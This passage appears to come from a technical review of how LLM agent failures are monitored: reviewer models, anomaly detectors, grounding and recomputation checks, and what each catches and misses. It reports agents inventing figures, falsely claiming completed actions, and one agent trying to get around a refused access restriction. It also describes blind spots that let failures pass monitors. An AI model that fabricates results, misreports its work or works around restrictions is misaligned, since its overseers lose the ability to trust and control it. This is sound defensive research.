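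If the software waits until a run ends to decide whether to keep its trace, it can keep the trace of every run that returned an error or took unusually long. But it has to hold each full trace until then, and it will still discard most silent failures, because they return no error and often take a normal amount of time.

A small detector can review runs much faster than a language model can. At the speeds Solomon and colleagues measured, 100,000 decisions made one at a time would take a reviewer model almost ten days and LumiMAS's detector about 95 minutes. A team could score every run with the detector and pass only the most suspicious to a reviewer model. This would miss any failures the detector ranks as normal, so the team should also review some runs chosen at random.

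### What a reviewer model receives

Some reviewer models receive only the user's request and the agent's final reply, which keeps the cost low. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) used a simulated customer-support desk to test what this approach misses. A script handled each case correctly, and Mohammadi then changed one step in copies of these runs, giving 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones with six kinds of fault.

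Four of the six kinds of fault leave the reply to the customer unchanged. For example, the agent refunds the right amount without checking that the customer is entitled to it. A reviewer model with 14 billion parameters, given only the request and the reply, flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the kind of fault.

Although the reviewer flagged some of the faulty copies, it detected none of the faults. It had received exactly the same text for the clean originals and flagged those just as often. To expose this problem, Mohammadi subtracts the share of clean originals that a reviewer flags from the share of their faulty copies that it flags. He calls the result *paired discrimination*, and here it was zero.

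Mohammadi then gave the same model the full trace and told it to check each step. It flagged all 200 runs with these four kinds of fault and none of the 100 clean runs. When he gave it the full trace but asked only about the reply, paired discrimination fell from 1.00 to 0.69. The model therefore needed both the full trace and an instruction to check each step.

Even with this instruction, the model did not reliably check the reply itself. To create another kind of fault, Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the reply. The model flagged one of these promises every time, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. Its paired discrimination on these faults was 0.18, close to the 0.16 it scored with only the request and the reply.

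A smaller model with eight billion parameters, also told to check each step, flagged every clean run. It also flagged 99% of the faulty runs, so a team that looked only at recall would have rated it the best reviewer.

Even the larger model's good result is somewhat uncertain, because with only 100 clean runs its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that this rate would lower precision to 55% if 5% of runs were faulty. He also used two fairly small models and faults he chose himself. A stronger model might check the promises better, but no model can detect a skipped check from a reply that is the same whether or not the check was done.

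### What a reviewer model looks for

A list of known violations gives the reviewer model clear questions to answer, and the answers are easy to count. But the results have no proper category for a problem that isn't on the list.

The built-in reviewer that Zhang and colleagues studied scores conversations on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone and personalised the service. Of the 30 recurring problems that people had confirmed, 15 fit none of these three categories. Those 15 include losing track of the customer's basket, mishandling order confirmation and ignoring an allergy.

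The reviewer could also write a free-text note about a suspected bug, and it did so in 125 of 220 conversations. A keyword search showed that 114 of these notes described problems with the basket or the confirmation. The reviewer had scored 113 of the 114 as failures of brand tone, the nearest category available, so anyone who read only the scores would have concluded that the problem was the agent's tone.

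None of the 125 notes stopped a release, because the team had not connected the reviewer model's scores to the software that decides whether a version passes. That software failed a version only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. It passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while people confirmed 23 distinct defects. This result is therefore weak evidence of how well the reviewer model detects problems.

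A more open instruction avoids the limits of a list but can cause many false alarms. An early version of Kaynar and colleagues' monitor asked a model only whether the agent's final answer was fabricated, and rejected the answer if the model said yes. Of 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The model could not reliably tell which answers were correct.

Giving a model a list of failures to look for does not guarantee few false alarms either. Solomon and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of five kinds of failure and asked it to review their test runs. It flagged 6% of healthy runs in one application and 87% in another.

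LumiMAS also tested letting its labelling model describe problems in its own words. The model could then label kinds of failure that were not on the list, and people who read the labels found them relevant. But it gave similar cases different names, so a team counting labels would have treated one recurring problem as two. For example, it labelled two cases of bias "Inconsistent Context Interpretation" and "Contextual Ambiguity Anomaly".

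A list of known problems works better than open notes for alerts that someone has to act on at once, because each entry can come with a planned response. Open notes are more useful for finding new problems, provided that someone reads them and adds what they find to the list.

### How far reviewer models agree

If two reviewer models often disagree about the same run, a team cannot rely on either verdict alone. Researchers usually measure agreement with *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

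kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kaynar and colleagues had two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sort 216 runs by behaviour. The judges agreed on 67% of the runs. They would agree on about 21% by chance, so kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was (0.67 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or 0.58. Kappa rose to 0.91 when the judges compared final answers with the known correct ones.

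Checking an agent's answer against a correct one is easier than sorting runs by behaviour, because the reviewer only has to compare two answers. To sort runs, it has to decide what the agent was doing, and one run may fit several categories. Teams can prepare correct answers for a test but rarely have them in ordinary use, so most monitoring resembles the sorting task. Agreement between the two reviewers also doesn't prove that they are accurate, since both came from the same developer and may share some mistakes.

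### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its employees use and published some results in March 2026. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports the company's own figures.

The monitor, which uses GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. It receives the full conversation, including the agent's written reasoning, tool calls and tool results. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules, assigns each suspicious case a category and a severity, and alerts staff. It covers 99.9% of these agents' traffic, so sampling does not cause it to miss rare cases.

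Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of traces. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those conversations were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent scheming against its users. The moderate alerts amount to fewer than one in 10,000 traces, few enough for people to investigate.

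In one case, an agent that was refused access tried to get around the restriction before complying. OpenAI found that the wording of its instructions to the agent had encouraged this. After OpenAI changed the wording, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

OpenAI cannot yet measure with confidence how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in ordinary traffic. It says that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and found others. But employees can report only what they notice, so this is a weak test for failures that are hard to see. In another test, in which an agent tried to sabotage code, the monitor made no mistakes, but OpenAI says that this test was easier than real use in several ways.

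OpenAI also did not design the monitor mainly to find wrong answers. An agent that adds up only half a file has followed the user's intent as far as it could tell and has broken no security rule, so the monitor could review the full trace and have no reason to raise an alert.

### Privacy and storage

OpenAI's monitor can examine so much because it receives complete conversations from the company's own staff. Other organisations may not want to keep such records of their customers. OpenTelemetry warns that messages to and from a model are likely to contain personal data, which is a reason not to record them unless a team opts in. OpenAI instead limits the intrusion by having a model review every conversation and showing people only the ones it flags.

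Size also limits what monitoring systems record. OpenTelemetry advises against recording the full definitions of an agent's tools by default because they can be large. It also allows software to shorten or filter messages before storing them, which saves space and can remove personal data but may mislead a reviewer. For example, if a stored tool result contains only half of a file and the record doesn't mark any cut, the reviewer cannot tell whether the tool returned only half or the monitoring software removed the rest.

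A team can sometimes avoid storing content by recording a measurement of it instead. The two row counts that would reveal the truncated sales file take up almost no space and contain no customer names, but someone has to think to record them before the failure occurs.

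## Anomaly detectors trained on normal runs

A one-class detector can flag a failure that nobody has described because it learns which values healthy runs produce. A team cannot know before a failure occurs whether row counts or some other measurement will reveal it, but it can record many measurements and train the detector on them.

### Turning steps into numbers

The detector takes each step as a list of numbers. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) uses 43 numbers per step in its basic version. The software computes 32 of them from the three-character sequences in the step's text, which requires no second model. Four measure the model's uncertainty in the words it generated. The other seven record the type of action, how long it took, how much text it produced and whether it returned an error.

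Naagarajan and Streif instead use the agent's *activations*, the values inside the neural network just before the agent acts. Llama-3.1-8B gives 4,096 of these numbers per step. Only a team that runs the model itself can record them, so a team that uses a provider's model has to work with text, timings and tool calls.

The software then builds a model of normal steps using only healthy runs and scores how far each new step departs from it. To set the threshold, Dubey scores a separate set of runs, again all healthy, takes the highest score from each, and picks the value that only a chosen share of the runs exceed. With 200 such runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, ten would exceed the threshold.

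### Distance from normal

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a step lies from the average healthy step. It takes into account how much each measurement normally varies and which measurements normally rise and fall together:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of numbers for the new step, and μ is the average of these lists over healthy steps. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies and how each pair varies together.

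Suppose a trace records the size of each file and the number of rows that the tool returned. In healthy runs, the two have a correlation of 0.9, since larger files have more rows. If a and b are the two measurements in standard deviations from their averages, and r is their correlation, the formula becomes:

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

A file that is 1.5 standard deviations larger than average and returns 1.5 standard deviations more rows than average has a distance of 1.5. If the same file returns 1.5 standard deviations *fewer* rows than average, the distance is 6.7, because a large file with few rows is unusual even though neither measurement is unusual alone. A half-read sales file could stand out this way if the trace contains both its size and its row count.

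Naagarajan and Streif use a simpler distance that ignores relationships between measurements and would give the same score to both files. The full version would need a covariance matrix with more than eight million distinct entries, and they had only 64 successful runs to estimate it from. They score each run by its most unusual step.

Counting the steps in a run gave an AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.787 for the detector, so run length alone provided much of the signal. In a version that combined three signals, using labelled failures to tune the weights raised the AUROC only from 0.859 to 0.862, so learning from successes alone worked almost as well, at least in this test.

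### Predicting the next step

A distance computed for each step separately ignores the order of steps. Reading a file is normal, but reading the same file for the fifth time is not. Dubey's main detector therefore predicts the measurements of the next step from the steps so far and compares the prediction with what the agent does:

q_t = the largest value, over all measurements, of ((predicted − actual) / usual error)²

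The software measures the usual error on healthy runs that it did not use for fitting. The formula takes the largest value, so one badly wrong prediction is enough to make a step surprising. The detector averages q_t over several predictors.

Each predictor is an *echo state network*. The software sets the network's connections at random and fits only the last layer, which turns the network's state into a prediction. Fitting takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a more conventional network that Dubey also tried. The difference matters to a team that has to refit the detector often.

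### Adding up small deviations

Some failures make every step slightly unusual and no step very unusual. The *cumulative sum* method, or CUSUM, adds up such deviations:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

S starts at 0. The value z_t is the surprise at step t, in standard deviations above the healthy average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose something goes wrong and z stays at 1, with k = 0.5:

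| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

If the alarm sounds when S exceeds 3, it sounds at step 7. If it sounded only when z exceeded 3 at a single step, it would never sound, however long the run lasted. In a healthy run, z averages about 0, so S keeps falling back towards 0.

Dubey computes separate sums for the text, the uncertainty and the actions, and raises an alarm if any of the three is too high. With a single sum, a change in the four uncertainty numbers could be missed among the other 39. The separate sums contributed more than the echo state network did. The conventional network performed better than the echo state network when Dubey gave it the same three sums.

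CUSUM takes time to raise an alarm, and would not have raised one if the agent in the example had finished at step 5. Dubey compared the prediction-based detector with a Mahalanobis detector on 1,002 runs with injected faults. The prediction-based detector caught 9 percentage points more of the failures when at most three steps followed the fault, and 40 points more when nine or more did. Both detectors missed about 30% of the failures.

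Many agent runs are too short to benefit from anomaly detectors. In AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of going wrong, and only 7% continued for nine or more.

Very slow changes can also escape detection. If z averages less than k, S never builds up. A predictor that bases each forecast on the latest steps also adjusts as the agent drifts, so surprise stays low at every step. Dubey found that slow drift away from the goal evaded every detector that relied on step-by-step surprise.

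### IBM's comparison of methods

In November 2025, Pathak and colleagues, mostly at IBM Research, published one of the first comparisons of anomaly detectors for agents. They collected runs from two multi-agent systems, one that answers stock market questions and one that researches and writes documents. They reduced each run to 16 features, such as the number of steps and tool calls, the total time and the amount of text.

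The best method, XGBoost, builds a series of decision trees from labelled examples of normal and anomalous runs. Support vector data description (SVDD), a one-class method, draws a tight boundary around the normal runs and flags whatever lies outside it. K-means sorts unlabelled runs into clusters, and the researchers treated small or sparse clusters as anomalous. The last row of the table gives the accuracy of a rule that flags every run.

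| Method | Learns from | Stock market | Research and writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Normal and anomalous runs | 98% | 95% |
| SVDD | Normal runs | 96% | 90% |
| K-means | Unlabelled runs | 85% | 83% |
| Flag every run | Nothing | 62% | 64% |

The small gap between XGBoost and SVDD suggests that a team can do without examples of failure, but the labels made the task easier than finding failures would be. About half of the anomalies in each system included a repeated call to an agent or tool, which counted as an anomaly by definition. A short script could find all of these without training. The detectors relied most on features such as the total number of steps and the number of distinct steps. Subtracting the second from the first roughly counts the repeats, so these features largely duplicated the label.

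A run also counted as anomalous if its trace contained an error or if it departed from the path an expert had written down for that request. None of the three criteria depends on whether the final answer was right, so a detector with perfect accuracy would not have flagged the run with the half-read sales file.

Anomalies were also the majority in both datasets, partly because the researchers gave some agents deliberately vague instructions. High accuracy is easier to reach with this mix than when failures are rare, and a detector can score well despite raising many false alarms. For the research and writing system, the published figures imply that SVDD flagged 12 of the 49 healthy test runs (24%).

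The paper gives the size of the stock market dataset as 4,275 runs, but its 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs add up to 4,725. The larger number is probably correct, because XGBoost's 14 test errors and 98.03% accuracy imply about 710 test runs, which is 15% of 4,725. The discrepancy therefore does not affect the accuracy figures.

### Detectors that learn from failures

A detector that learns from examples of failure may be useful, but its test results provide little evidence of how well it would detect failures that nobody anticipated. XGBoost and *TrajAD* both learn from such examples. *TrajAD* altered one step in each of a set of correct runs and had a language model write the rest of the run as if the agent had carried on from the error. It then trained a four-billion-parameter model on more than 60,000 runs, half of them faulty.

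Training raised the model's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged here over normal and faulty runs) from 70% to 82%. After training, the model also correctly named the faulty step and described the error in 54% of cases, up from 6%.

When the developers left all tasks set in simulated physical environments out of training, the model still scored 83% on those tasks. This is good evidence that it can work in new settings. It does not show that the model can find new kinds of fault, because the faults in these tasks were of the same three kinds as in training: failing the task, wasting steps and continuing when the agent should stop.

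Detectors trained on examples of failure can also raise many false alarms. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a classifier trained on 35,000 artificial traces that flagged 66.7% of harmless runs.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) comes closer to a one-class detector. Its model learned from 5,752 good runs. The model checks whether the agent's list of actions suits the task and whether it can compress and accurately rebuild that list. F1 was 0.92 with both checks, 0.82 with only the first, and 0.75 with only the second.

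Advani still needed failures to choose the threshold. GPT-5 produced them by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into good runs, such as a search for new apps during a request about roaming charges. The detector scored between 0.88 and 0.94 on the main test, which used failures made in the same way. It may do less well on failures that do not resemble these.

Advani also tested the detector on two outside collections, where it caught 86% and 92% of the failures. But these collections contained no healthy runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The method uses only the agent's actions, not the tools' output, so it could not detect a truncated file.

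*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) shows how misleading artificial examples can be. On one artificial benchmark, a simple classifier based on word frequencies separated hijacked agents from others almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. It had learned the wording patterns of the program that generated the data. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training runs but in fewer than 5% of the hijacked ones. On a second benchmark, the same classifier scored 0.52, about chance.

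A fairer test of whether a detector catches unanticipated failures would keep one kind of failure out of development entirely, then test the detector on it. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and list one, of a detector called Skynet, that used unseen kinds of anomaly.

In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted a detector and set its threshold using only successful runs, about 100 of them. The detector looks for the steps that caused a failure in runs that a person or test has already marked as failed. It reached an F1 of 0.44, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5. A standard one-class method that scores each step separately reached 0.41, so most of the gain over GPT-5 came from comparing steps with normal ones, and little came from modelling their order.

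Yeh and colleagues set their detector's threshold so that 20% of the steps in successful runs exceed it. If steps were independent, about 89% of successful ten-step runs would contain at least one flagged step, so the detector would need a different threshold to decide whether a run had failed.

### Loops, corrupted content and invented numbers

Dubey's detector needs no failed runs to fit it or set its threshold, and Dubey tested it more widely than most such detectors have been tested. The August 2026 preprint covers 2,823 runs by three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to one passage, 770 of the runs used real tools, but according to another, all of them did, so it is unclear how realistic the full set was.

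The table shows how often the detector caught each kind of injected fault. Each range covers up to nine datasets, since not every dataset contained every fault.

| Injected fault | Share detected |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| One tool error leads to others | 17–100% |
| The agent suddenly changes its goal | 66–86% in four of five datasets |
| A tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
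| A search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The detector works well on faults that change the agent's actions, but poorly on faults that change only the content the agent works with. The pattern was the same on an outside benchmark of unsafe runs, where the detector flagged 51% of runs in which the agent used more privileges than it should, but only 4% of runs in which the agent gave inaccurate information.

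Dubey then added nine measurements of the tool results, such as how far a result differs from the query and whether it contains strange characters. Detection of content faults rose from 27% to 58%, and detection of behavioural faults rose from 74% to 79%. But Dubey chose these measurements because the earlier version had missed corrupted content. The gain shows that a team can improve a detector once it knows what kind of failure to expect, but it is weaker evidence of how well the detector would catch failures that nobody has seen.

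For a more natural test, Dubey ran an agent 30 times without injecting faults, at a high *temperature*, which makes a model's output more random. Eleven runs failed. In three of them the agent reported made-up counts, and the detector caught one. In seven others the agent stopped without giving an answer, and a five-line rule caught all seven. The detector tended to rank failed runs as *less* suspicious than healthy ones, with an AUROC between 0.31 and 0.42.

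Three fabrications are too few to estimate a detection rate. Dubey planned a larger study and decided in advance that it would need at least ten cases. The first 55 runs produced only two, so Dubey made no claim. There is still good reason to expect poor results, because an agent can write an invented number as quickly as a real one, after the same tool calls and in the same kind of sentence. Dubey plotted the CUSUM score for one run containing a fabrication, and it stayed flat throughout.

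### A detector and a reviewer model on the same data

Dubey also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a reviewer model on 161 prompts from one dataset. It caught 55% of the failures and flagged 5% of the healthy cases. It caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted content in the agent's context. The detector had caught all the cases with corrupted context in that dataset.

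A language model can compare an agent's actions with the user's request, which explains why it did well on goals. It may miss corrupted content that reads well, while the detector can flag a change in the numbers without understanding the text. But the detector's perfect result comes from a single dataset, and it missed most of the wrong documents and malformed results elsewhere. The comparison is stronger evidence that the two methods miss different failures than that either one catches every failure of a given kind.

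Dubey also simulated a combination in which the detector, which takes less than a millisecond per step, checks everything and sends only suspicious cases to the reviewer model. Assuming the reviewer catches 90% of failures, the combination found 82% as many failures as reviewing every step would. With the reviewer's measured accuracy, it found 43% as many, with 6% as many model calls as reviewing every step.

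### Recalibration

Even a harmless change of model can make a one-class detector useless. Dubey fitted the detector on runs by Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to runs by Llama-3.1-8B with the same tasks, tools and injected faults. The AUROC was 0.527, barely better than chance, and the detector flagged 75% of healthy runs. After Dubey refitted it on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885. The Llama failures were therefore detectable, but the original detector had learned what was normal for Qwen.

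Sometimes a detector moved to a new setting still ranks runs well, but its threshold no longer works. On AFTraj-2K, Dubey's detector ranked runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745. But at a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 4.8% of the failures, no more than flagging runs at random would.

A detector can perform worse even when the agent stays the same. Naagarajan and Streif used a language model to play the customer in their tests. When they replaced GPT-4o in that role with an open model, the AUROC of a detector based on the conversation text fell from 0.805 to 0.547. The detector based on activations did not get worse, with an AUROC of 0.810.

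New tools cause similar problems, as Solomon and colleagues found when they added a weather tool to their trip planner. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of known tools from their detectors to simulate new ones. One detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74% when every name was hidden. When they also hid some names at random during training, the rate stayed between 5% and 7%. These detectors were trained on examples of attacks, but a one-class detector that uses tool names could have the same weakness.

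The new set of confirmed healthy runs can be small. Naagarajan and Streif found that their detector's ranking stayed stable with as few as five successful runs and remained useful when about 30% of the reference runs were unrecognised failures. Setting the threshold takes more runs, because five are too few to distinguish a 10% false-alarm rate from a 20% one.

Even a few successful runs can be hard to collect. Of the models that Naagarajan and Streif tried on their customer-service tasks, only Llama-3.1 succeeded often enough to provide a reference set. An agent that rarely succeeds would benefit most from monitoring, but it produces few successful runs for training the detector.

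Abbasi and colleagues tried to do without confirmed runs. They took 200 unlabelled runs from a new domain and set the threshold so that the detector raised alarms as often as before. One detector's false-alarm rate fell from 50–72% to 22–31%, which is still high. After the same adjustment, another detector caught only 12–27% of attacks.

### False alarms when failures are rare

In a separate comparison, at the low temperature Dubey used for normal operation, the detector caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs, or 17%. Suppose a company has an agent with these rates that completes 10,000 runs, and one run in 100 fails:

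| | Runs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 100 | 54 | 46 |
| Healthy | 9,900 | 1,683 | 8,217 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,737 | 8,263 |

Only 3.1% of the alarms are real. If each takes a person five minutes to check, the team spends about 145 hours finding 54 failures and misses the other 46. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it was measured on only 63 healthy runs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 29%, which would mean about 1,000 to 2,800 false alarms.

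The general formula, with p for the share of runs that fail, R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate, is:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

With the same detector, precision depends heavily on p:

| Share of runs that fail | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 76% |

Published tests usually resemble the lower rows. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. AUROC does not depend on how common failures are, so it does not show how precision drops when they are rare. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of runs contained attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each correct one.

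The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of healthy run. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs and 39% of harmless runs designed to look suspicious. Its precision would be 11.7% if all healthy runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were designed to look suspicious. An agent that often has to retry calls or find an alternative route will therefore cause more false alarms than one that does routine work.

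If 1% of runs fail, a detector that catches 54% of failures needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% for half of its alarms to be real. None of the one-class detectors described here has shown both that recall and a false-alarm rate that low. Dubey's rule-based checks, which recalculate an answer from the tool results, raised no false alarms on the same 63 healthy runs.

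## Checking reported results against the data the agent received

The rule-based checks that raised no false alarms on Dubey's 63 healthy runs compare what the agent reported with what its tools returned, rather than looking for unusual behaviour.

Suppose an agent reads the whole sales file and reports a total of 49,750 instead of 48,750. Its behaviour may look exactly like that of a correct run, but the error is easy to catch by adding up the rows in the trace.

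A wrong total won't match the rows, whether the agent misread a digit, guessed, or did something nobody has thought of. This check therefore doesn't require designers to list the ways an agent might go wrong. They only have to decide in advance which results to check and what counts as support for them.

### Tracing each value to a tool result

A *grounding check* tests whether the values an agent reports come from the tool results it received. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes a failure that such a check would catch. An agent was asked how much load one point in a test power network could take, and it answered about 127 megawatts without running the simulation. The simulation gives a limit of 3.9 megawatts.

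Shamseldein's software now scans each answer for patterns such as a number followed by "MW", and adds a warning if the agent has not run an analytical tool. This test is coarse, because one simulation call exempts every number in the answer and the scan can miss unusual phrasing. For questions about capacity, the software therefore runs the simulation itself instead of letting the model answer from memory. In later tests the agents fabricated nothing, whether these two defences were on or off, so the tests do not show that the defences work.

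A stricter design records where each number came from. In *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026), the analysis agent must supply a map linking every reported quantity to a particular tool output, and another component checks the final recommendation against the map.

Checks also differ in strictness. Kaynar and colleagues' check rejects an answer only if none of its main values appears in any tool result, so an answer with one value from a tool result and one invented value passes. Dubey's check requires every amount of money to match a tool result or an arithmetic combination of results. It has to allow combinations because agents often report sums and differences, but this makes chance matches more likely. Twenty numbers form 190 pairs, and the sum, difference, product and two ratios of each pair give 950 more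 values that an invented figure could match by chance. Dubey's check raised no false alarms on 25 healthy runs. When Dubey provoked models into inventing input figures, the check caught six of 11.

A correct answer can also fail a grounding check. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, asked three models where a software project defines a given function or class, and tested whether every name, file path and number in the answer had appeared in a tool result. Under the default instructions, none of Qwen3.5-397B's answers passed, yet 49.7% were correct. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the models were recalling popular projects from their training data. Across the models, the share of correct answers fell from 52% to 24% as the projects became less popular. Flagging a remembered answer may still be useful, because the answer becomes outdated when someone moves the function.

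Refusals always pass this check because they contain no values to trace. When Elkoussy and Perez told Gemma-4-31B to either answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, the share of its answers that passed rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but most of the gain came from refusals. A team that reports a grounding rate should count refusals separately.

### Recomputing totals

If an agent adds up a column without calling the calculator, the correct total may not appear in any tool result. A recomputation check takes the rows from the trace, repeats the calculation in ordinary code and compares the results. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor does this before rejecting a value it cannot match to a source, so that it doesn't reject correct sums.

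The code has to apply the calculation the task called for. Kaynar and colleagues' version covers only sums, averages and counts, so it wrongly rejected some correct answers when the task required a further step, such as converting a total.

How many failures recomputation finds depends on the agents and their tasks. In one of Dubey's tests, 36 of 56 failures were arithmetic errors. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 190 wrong answers from agents on financial questions and found only two errors of arithmetic, sign or accounting. In one of these, the agent correctly calculated that −27 + 21 = −6 but then reported an *increase* of $6 million. Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence accounted for 76% of the wrong answers, and a wrong definition or method for 17%. These shares are approximate because a language model assigned the categories and no person checked them.

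### Testing the shape of a tool's output

A shape check examines each tool result before the agent uses it. Engineers describe what a valid result looks like, and software compares each result with that description. For a table, the description can simply require the expected columns and number of rows, no missing values, and dates in the right format. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) applies these tests to some of the files that models produce.

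*RSure-Agent* (2026), a system for analysing satellite and aerial images, first uses rules that need little compute to check required fields, coordinates and numerical statistics. Only results that pass go to a language model, which checks their meaning.

Dubey's shape check flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, which is much stronger evidence of a low false-alarm rate than the 63 runs used for the other checks. It caught 46% of the runs with corrupted content and 44% of the loops, but none of the other injected faults. It misses a wrong number if the format is right. It raised 215 of its 218 alarms within one step of the fault.

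### Required calls and finished runs

An agent that has to add up sales from four regions may open only three of the files. Its total can still be traced to tool results and will match a sum recomputed from them. A *coverage check* catches the omission by comparing the calls in the trace with a list of calls the task requires.

*AgentLTL* lets engineers also write rules about the order of calls, in a form of logic that describes sequences. For example:

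G(search → F cite)

G means "at every point in the run" and F means "at some later point", so the rule requires the agent to follow every search with a citation. Software can block a call that breaks a rule, but if a rule requires something to happen eventually, the software has to wait until the run ends to find a violation.

Rules stricter than the task requires will flag good runs. In Elkoussy and Perez's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro satisfied only 15% of the rules about the overall order of calls, although 94% of its answers were correct. People who know the task have to write the rules, and Elkoussy and Perez did not study the effects of badly written ones.

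A *completion check* confirms that the run finished. For example, Dubey's five-line rule detects runs that stop without an answer by flagging any run whose last step is empty or contains only a tool call. It raised no false alarms in a set of 30 runs.

An agent can report that it finished a task when it did not. *StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer, uses a separate checker that receives the task and access to the machine but none of the agent's messages. The checker must find the calendar, database or file named in the task and inspect what the agent saved there. If the result is wrong, the agent gets up to three rounds of correction. This kind of check would catch the airline agent that claimed to have made a refund, because the database contained no refund.

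### Two systems that combine checks

Kaynar and colleagues' monitor applies four stages to each final answer:

1. Code compares the main values with the tool results.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor tells the agent to restate its result.
3. Code recomputes sums, averages and counts.
4. A language model checks only whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

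The result is recomputed before the first stage rejects any answer. A rejected answer goes back to the agent with an instruction, and the agent may revise it once, so a wrong rejection does not necessarily lose a correct answer. This design replaced the early version, which relied on a model's verdict and rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

| Outcome in runs with a planned fault | No monitor | Without stage 4 | Full monitor |
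|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
| Fabricated, truncated results only | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

All four agents fabricated less often. The share of correct answers rose from 19% to 39% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 68% to 74% for DeepSeek-V4. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 points.

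The full monitor includes the reviewer model, which is stronger than any of the agents and advises them during their runs. This advice may account for some of the gain, especially in correct answers, so the results do not show how much the checks on the final answer would achieve alone.

Dubey's system needs no second model. In runs at the temperature used for normal operation, the checks caught 60% of failures, or 96% once Dubey added the coverage check. The statistical detector caught 54% of the same failures. The checks raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%.

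Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in those runs, which inflates the figures. A fairer test applied the unchanged checks to 120 later runs. They caught 54% of failures, or 93% with coverage, and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs. On the same tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, they caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the ten healthy runs.

They also caught all 26 fabrications that Dubey provoked, because the stated totals did not match the tool results. In the later test, the checks found all 36 arithmetic errors but only four of eight unprovoked fabrications. The high overall rates also depend on the tasks, which have a known set of required calls and a total that code can recompute, whereas many agents do work that has neither.

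### The half-read sales file

The agent that received half of a sales file and reported 32,000 instead of 48,750 passes all five kinds of check:

| Check | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing | The calculator returned 32,000 | Pass |
| Recomputation | The rows in the trace add up to 32,000 | Pass |
| Shape | Every row has the expected columns | Pass |
| Coverage | The agent read the file and added up the column | Pass |
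| Completion | The run ended with an answer | Pass |

When a result is truncated to half its rows, recomputing the agent's answer from those rows gives the same wrong answer. This is why Kaynar and colleagues' monitor detected few truncated results, and none without its fourth stage.

Comparing the number of rows the agent received with an expected count would catch the fault. If the file has 200 rows and the read returned 100, a separate command can count the lines in the file directly, and the software can stop the agent before it adds anything up. The count has to bypass the faulty read. If the reading tool counts the rows after cutting them, both numbers will be 100 and the check will pass.

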